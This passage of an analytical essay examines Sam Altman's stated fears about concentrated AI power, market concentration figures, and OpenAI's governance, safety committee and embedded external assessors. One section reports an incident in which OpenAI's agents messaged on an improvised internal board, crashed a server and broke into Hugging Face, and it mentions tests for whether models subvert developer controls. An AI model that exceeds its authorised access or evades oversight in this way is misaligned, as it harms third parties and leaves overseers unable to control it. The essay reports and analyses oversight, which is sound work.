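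The "dear peasants" impression helps OpenAI in a different way, if listeners take it to be about Anthropic. Anthropic markets its caution as a virtue, and a bank may well pay extra for a supplier that worries about safety. Altman presents the same caution as a wish to control other people. His description could appeal to business customers, a market where OpenAI has been behind, because a company that builds products on someone else's model has good reason to fear losing access to it.

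There is little sign that Altman's attacks on Anthropic have worked. He called the company authoritarian in February, and Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between April and the end of July. OpenAI's business sales then grew quickly too, but few finance directors choose a supplier for its views on human autonomy, and better models are enough to explain the growth.

### A "forever low margin" utility

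Altman made a version of this pitch to business customers at a Stripe conference. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, which Stripe published in May 2026, Collison, Stripe's chief executive, raised the fear that AI companies would take over their own customers' businesses in one industry after another. "I think some of them do want that," Altman said. "We don't."

Altman said he wanted OpenAI to be more like Stripe, which processes payments and earns more when its customers do. OpenAI would sell intelligence the way a utility sells power, and other companies would build on it. He would be happy with a "forever low margin" as long as the business could be huge and grow fast.

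Cheap AI would give small companies more power than expensive AI would, so this is consistent with what he told Senra. But you can't infer much about a seller's power from a low margin. To make $10 billion in profit, a company needs $25 billion in sales at a 40% margin and $100 billion at a 10% margin. A company that chooses low margins therefore has to become enormous, and its prices make it very hard for a smaller competitor with the same costs to compete. Altman didn't mention that governments usually regulate the prices of utilities, such as water and electricity companies, because customers have no other supplier.

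He also expected competition to keep margins low anyway, because customers can switch so easily, and he noted with some satisfaction that many had recently left a competitor's coding product for OpenAI's. If he is right, OpenAI is giving up profits it could not have kept. Easy switching would also limit OpenAI's power, which should reassure anyone who shares his fear. But it is hard to reconcile with the single AI service he described in 2025, whose main attraction is the information it already has about you.

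### Evidence that self-interest is not the whole explanation

Altman's concern is older than ChatGPT and Anthropic, so neither market share nor a quarrel with Amodei can explain how it began. Self-interest could still have played a part, because in 2015 OpenAI was a small newcomer competing with Google for researchers, and the worry that one big company would own AI gave them a good reason to join. Still, Altman has kept the same concern as OpenAI went from challenger to market leader, and he might have dropped a purely tactical one.

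Altman's support for measures that would hurt OpenAI financially is better evidence of his sincerity. The share levy he suggested and the taxes in OpenAI's April blueprint would both cost the company money. OpenAI also gave away gpt-oss, though not its best models. None of this has cost the company much so far. A tax or a share levy would also fall on its competitors, and Altman risks little by supporting them while no legislature is close to passing either.

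OpenAI did give something up in one case, when it put other companies' apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025. It could have shown their results in its own design and kept the customer relationship. Altman told Stratechery that this might have been slightly better for users but bad for the other companies, and that he "really didn't want us to do that". OpenAI let the partners keep their names, screens and direct link to the customer. The choice was partly practical, because OpenAI needed partners to sign up, but a company trying to capture everything would probably have kept the customer relationship for itself.

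His support for a slowdown would be the most convincing evidence, because it could cost OpenAI billions. But OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models within about three months of Altman telling Axios that safety would probably set the company's pace. OpenAI may have held back stronger models or spent longer on safety than it otherwise would have, but customers saw no obvious pause. If it delays a finished model while its sales are below target, that will be better evidence of Altman's priorities than the September statements.

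### The same test for the others

Anthropic can gain from restrictions in several ways. Its API customers are the most able to replace a closed model with a much cheaper open-weight one, so tight rules on open models would protect a large part of its revenue. It can also afford safety tests more easily than a new competitor can. When it announces that a model is too dangerous for the public, it also advertises the model's capability to businesses. Restricting Mythos may also have been convenient, since Epoch AI found that Anthropic had much less computing capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025 and was trying to get more to meet demand.

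But Amodei was cautious before he had a company to protect. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while he was at Google. In 2019, when he was leading research at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so it had little to gain from withholding it except publicity.

Anthropic has also acted against its commercial interests. It gave up sales every month that it kept Mythos from ordinary customers, and Amodei argued against banning businesses from using Chinese models when a ban would have helped him. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus that AI could pose an "existential risk" is weaker evidence, because companies going public list every danger they can think of to avoid lawsuits. The draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in the autumn fits self-interest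 better, because it was much weaker than Amodei's own June proposals. So Anthropic's record is about as mixed as OpenAI's, though it has given up more revenue for its principles.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed the July letter on open weights. When models are free, people can spend more on the chips and data centres that run them, which helps Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft also supplies OpenAI, so it can earn money whether open or closed models become more popular. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Free models could spread control over AI software while ownership of the hardware became more concentrated.

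Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud business. Meta uses AI to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram and to sell advertisements there. It mostly wants open weights so that no other company can charge it for a technology it needs. Meta spent heavily on models that it then gave away, a larger commitment than Nvidia or Microsoft can cite in the letter. But it kept its newest model closed in spring 2026, when its market position had changed, which suggests that it was acting out of self-interest.

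### Does the motive matter?

All these companies recommend policies that would help them, so if a motive were enough to refute an argument, it would refute all of theirs. A landlord has an obvious interest in opposing rent control, but that interest doesn't affect whether rent control reduces the supply of housing. Anyone can likewise examine the reasons for Altman's claim that a few people should not control a powerful technology, and many people with no shares in OpenAI agree with him.

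Altman has said that OpenAI has never taken a 10% risk of AI killing people. Outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the company's evidence, and he has a strong interest in their believing it. The same is true of Anthropic's statements about how dangerous Mythos was. When outsiders can't check a claim, the speaker's interest in being believed is a good reason to demand independent testing, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

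Motives also help explain what people leave out of their arguments, so knowing what Altman and Amodei sell helps a reader find the omissions. In the Senra interview, Altman talked about customers who build on OpenAI's platform but said little about what happens if they come to depend on it. Amodei writes at length about misuse of open models, but it is his critics who dwell on how restrictions would help Anthropic's sales.

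### How concentrated is the market?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal companies score 5 × 20² = 2,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Epoch AI has published enough independent data to compare shares of use and computing capacity for five developers. The shares of use below come from its survey with Ipsos. ChatGPT received 31 of the five chatbots' combined 68 percentage points, which gives OpenAI 45.6%. The shares of computing capacity come from Epoch AI's median estimates of what each developer used.

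| Developer | Share of weekly use by US adults, March 2026 | Share of computing capacity used, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45.6% | 28.4% |
| Google | 30.9% | 25.8% |
| Meta | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| xAI | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| Anthropic | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| **Index** | **3,244** | **2,219** |

The market is highly concentrated by use, and OpenAI is clearly first. The five are not far from equal in computing capacity, and the ranges of error for OpenAI and Google overlap so much that either could be ahead. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, based on February interviews about which chatbots people ever use, also supports the result for use. Its numbers give a concentration index of 3,047 for the same five.

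The index has to be calculated differently for revenue, because Google and Meta do not publish separate figures for their chatbots. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market in August. OpenAI's $40 billion was about 20% of that, and Anthropic's $65 billion was about 32.5%. Those two shares contribute 20² + 32.5² = 1,456 to the index. The total would be close to that if the rest of the market were many tiny companies, and higher if it included any large ones. Anthropic ranks first by revenue, though its lead would shrink if both companies counted partner sales the same way.

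The answer also depends on which companies the market includes. An index for five companies can't fall below 2,000, so the 2,219 for computing capacity is a better measure of how evenly they share it than of their power over everyone else. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. If they used exactly half, they would contribute only about 555 to a worldwide index (2,219 × 0.5²).

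The ranking changes again when companies are ranked by the chips they own. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most. OpenAI would hardly appear, because it rents nearly all of its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents nearly all of its chips, mainly from Amazon and Google.

Visits to chatbot websites show the fastest change. ChatGPT's share fell from 77.6% to 53.7% in a year, while Gemini's rose from 7.3% to 26.7%. With smaller chatbots included, the index fell from about 6,120 to about 3,690. Altman told Stratechery in October 2025 that AI would not be a winner-take-all market, and so far he has been right. This offers some reassurance about his fear that one company could control AI, but much less about control by a handful of companies.

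OpenAI belongs to that handful on nearly every measure. It has the most users by a wide margin and uses about as much computing capacity as Google's AI lab. Among AI developers that report their sales, only Anthropic earns more. OpenAI's position is weaker because it has to rent its chips and its business customers can leave for Claude. Market shares don't measure the kind of power that Altman finds most frightening. A company could finish a far stronger model than anyone else's and use it only internally, without adding any users, sales or visits to these figures.

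## Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's directors would decide whether the company could keep its strongest model to itself, and Altman is one of them. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." By the standard he applies to others, OpenAI has too much power unless someone can overrule him in practice.

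### Shares and votes

OpenAI has had two parts since it restructured on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Both parts share the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

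According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors only by a two-thirds vote, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

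If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, holders of nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). Microsoft could block the removal by also voting against it, because employees and other investors hold only 47% of the shares. If a removal succeeded, the Foundation would fill the empty seats, so the other shareholders can't install a director of their own.

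The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. Nearly all of them also sit on the Group's board, so most of the people meant to supervise the company also run it. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are prominent OpenAI customers.

### What the attorneys general obtained

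In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court. OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described this as its board's decision, made after "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and both offices. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Either way, this is the clearest case of public officials changing who controls OpenAI.

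The two officials agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for 20 commitments. Under the most important one, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the Group's board but cannot sit on it.

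The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed also requires quarterly meetings with senior executives and public reports on the mission at least once a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

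These commitments protect the public better against loss of control than against concentrated power. The mission-only rule doesn't obviously cover lobbying, prices, or a decision to sell the best model to a few favoured customers. The directors can weigh the mission against profit on such matters, as in any public benefit corporation. The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up its Class N shares. The attorney general would have three weeks to object, but no automatic veto.

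### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit had even more legal control in 2023 than it has now. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist. Nobody seriously disputed their right to dismiss him. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

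Investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

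The board could dismiss its chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay. Without them, the directors would have controlled very little, because Microsoft supplied the computers. Besides their loyalty, the employees had a financial stake, as they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By June 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so a board that dismissed the chief executive today would be threatening a company worth about ten times as much.

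The directors also weakened their position by explaining almost nothing at the time. In 2024, Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. This would have been a strong argument to make that weekend. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded that trust had broken down, that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct did not require it. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

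When the nonprofit's directors overruled Altman, the staff and investors reversed their decision, and neither group had any duty to humanity as a whole. More than nine in ten employees wanted him back. His supporters can fairly say that this is more backing than most chief executives could claim, but it came from a few hundred well-paid insiders rather than from the public.

### What the Musk lawsuit disclosed

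OpenAI's founders fought over control in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company that could raise more money. According to OpenAI, Elon Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public.

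In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that they could either leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018. Brockman wrote in his private notes in 2017 that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him.

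These messages are good evidence that OpenAI's founders sincerely feared one person controlling AGI, because they raised the fear in private, when they weren't promoting anything. The messages also show that two of the people who knew Altman best had doubts about both Altman's and Musk's wish for control.

The Foundation kept control despite the lawsuit. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to stop the restructuring while the case continued, and the restructuring went ahead that October. The case came to trial in spring 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) recorded that in September, four months after the trial testimony, the Foundation still held its Class N shares and Altman was still on the board.

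Musk could bring such a case partly because he had given OpenAI about $38 million. Ordinary people usually cannot sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, because American states leave that to their attorneys general.

### Whether the safety committee works

The trial also produced the best evidence that the nonprofit sometimes restrains the company. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether the delays hurt the company.

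The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. Not For Private Gain describes what happened, based on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

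The committee had the authority to intervene, since its remit covers the development of models as well as their release. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. A committee of part-time directors depends on the company for information, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anybody to help supervise the Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit is supposed to be able to stop a release.

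The campaign Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on all 20 commitments in September. It considered five met and eight presumably met. It thought OpenAI might be breaching three, which concern the mission-only rule, support for the nonprofit and the independence of directors. The rest were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The campaign is a critic of OpenAI and had no access to private meetings or contracts. But it rated OpenAI fairly generously where evidence was missing, which makes its three complaints more credible.

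The committee has since gained a member who is likely to take safety seriously. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it enough. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

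Christiano's arrival may also help OpenAI keep a promise to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to do so. Delaware's version of the promise would count a new director who serves only on that board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which read literally means someone who was already on the board in 2025.

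### Four assessors inside the company

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and on 12 September Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access would matter. Outside testers usually see a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident began much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

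In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation.

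Goodfire, the fourth, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He welcomes the programme, which no law required, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

The terms support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively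 with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI sees them first and can ask them to remove confidential material. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

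In September OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed, but the case for delay is much weaker when a finding concerns the company's conduct.

Transluce's agreement has a more serious gap. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn least about the models that could give the company a hidden lead. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but everyone else will have to rely on the committee.

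### What a stock market listing would change

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the American securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that the company had not settled the timing and saw advantages in staying private. Dina mentions 2027 as a possible date.

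A stock market listing would give outsiders more information, because a listed company must publish audited accounts and its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. New shareholders would still have few important votes, because they could not appoint a director while the Foundation keeps its Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and those of the safety committee would survive a listing.

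Listing would also make it much easier to sue over the mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders who accuse a public benefit corporation's directors of failing to balance profit with its public purpose must together own at least 2% of its shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, and a few hundred people could raise that. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because courts give directors a lot of discretion.

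Microsoft has influence that does not depend on votes. Fortune (2025) reported that in the October 2025 deal, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the arrival of AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Before the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, over which the nonprofit had reserved authority for itself. The Foundation gave up that authority, so it now has only its general powers over directors and safety.

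### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of its directors over time. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust's original terms allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's trust is more independent of management than OpenAI's Foundation, because its trustees are not the same people as Anthropic's directors. OpenAI's structure is better in another respect, because a charity controls the company. This gives two elected attorneys general a continuing right to ask whether it serves its mission, a right they don't have over Anthropic. Nobody knows whether the trust would do better than OpenAI's board did in 2023, because the trust has never publicly tried to remove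 Amodei.

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy some. The listing brings some disclosure but gives small shareholders almost no control over the company. Anthropic's promise of deeper access for evaluators also has limits. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That motive is reasonable, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

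### What a member of the public can do

| | Block a release | Obtain information | Remove Altman | Sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's directors | Yes, through the safety committee | Yes | Yes, by replacing the Group's directors if necessary | Yes, to enforce the Foundation's contracts |
| Attorneys general | Only through a court | Yes, at regular meetings | Only through a court | Yes |
| Other shareholders | No | Some | No, though they can remove some directors | Yes, with a large enough stake |
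| Employees | No | Yes, about their own work | No, but they can threaten to leave | Mainly over their own treatment |
| Embedded assessors | No | Yes, within an agreed scope | No | No special right |
| Members of the public | No | Only what others publish | No | Only for harm to themselves |

Members of the public therefore have no direct way to influence OpenAI's decisions. They can answer its surveys or stop using ChatGPT, but neither obliges the company to do anything. The closest they come to a vote is indirect, through the elections for attorney general in Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". About 40 million people live in the two states, roughly 0.5% of humanity, and few of them choose an attorney general based on the candidates'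 views on AI.

OpenAI argues that its structure is still much better than an ordinary company's. Few businesses have a nonprofit that appoints every director, a rule that puts the mission above profit on safety, or a committee that can stop a product. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor adds that the Foundation's stake lets it pay for charitable work on a huge scale, with more to spend as the company succeeds. That would spread the money but give the recipients no more say over AI. The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want fast growth, especially since it gets extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold.

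Critics reply that the Foundation hardly uses the control it has. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman.

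Weissman's claim is too strong, because the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and Kolter's committee has since delayed model releases. But the dismissal met resistance and lasted less than five days, while no one resisted the delays. The critics are right that the Foundation has yet to win a serious dispute with Altman in public.

OpenAI could give outsiders more power without waiting for Congress. It could publish the contract that defines the safety committee's right of approval, pay for staff who work only for the committee, and let people outside the company choose some of the Foundation's directors. In 2024 Altman wanted the nonprofit's board to answer to the whole world, but the board still chooses its own members.
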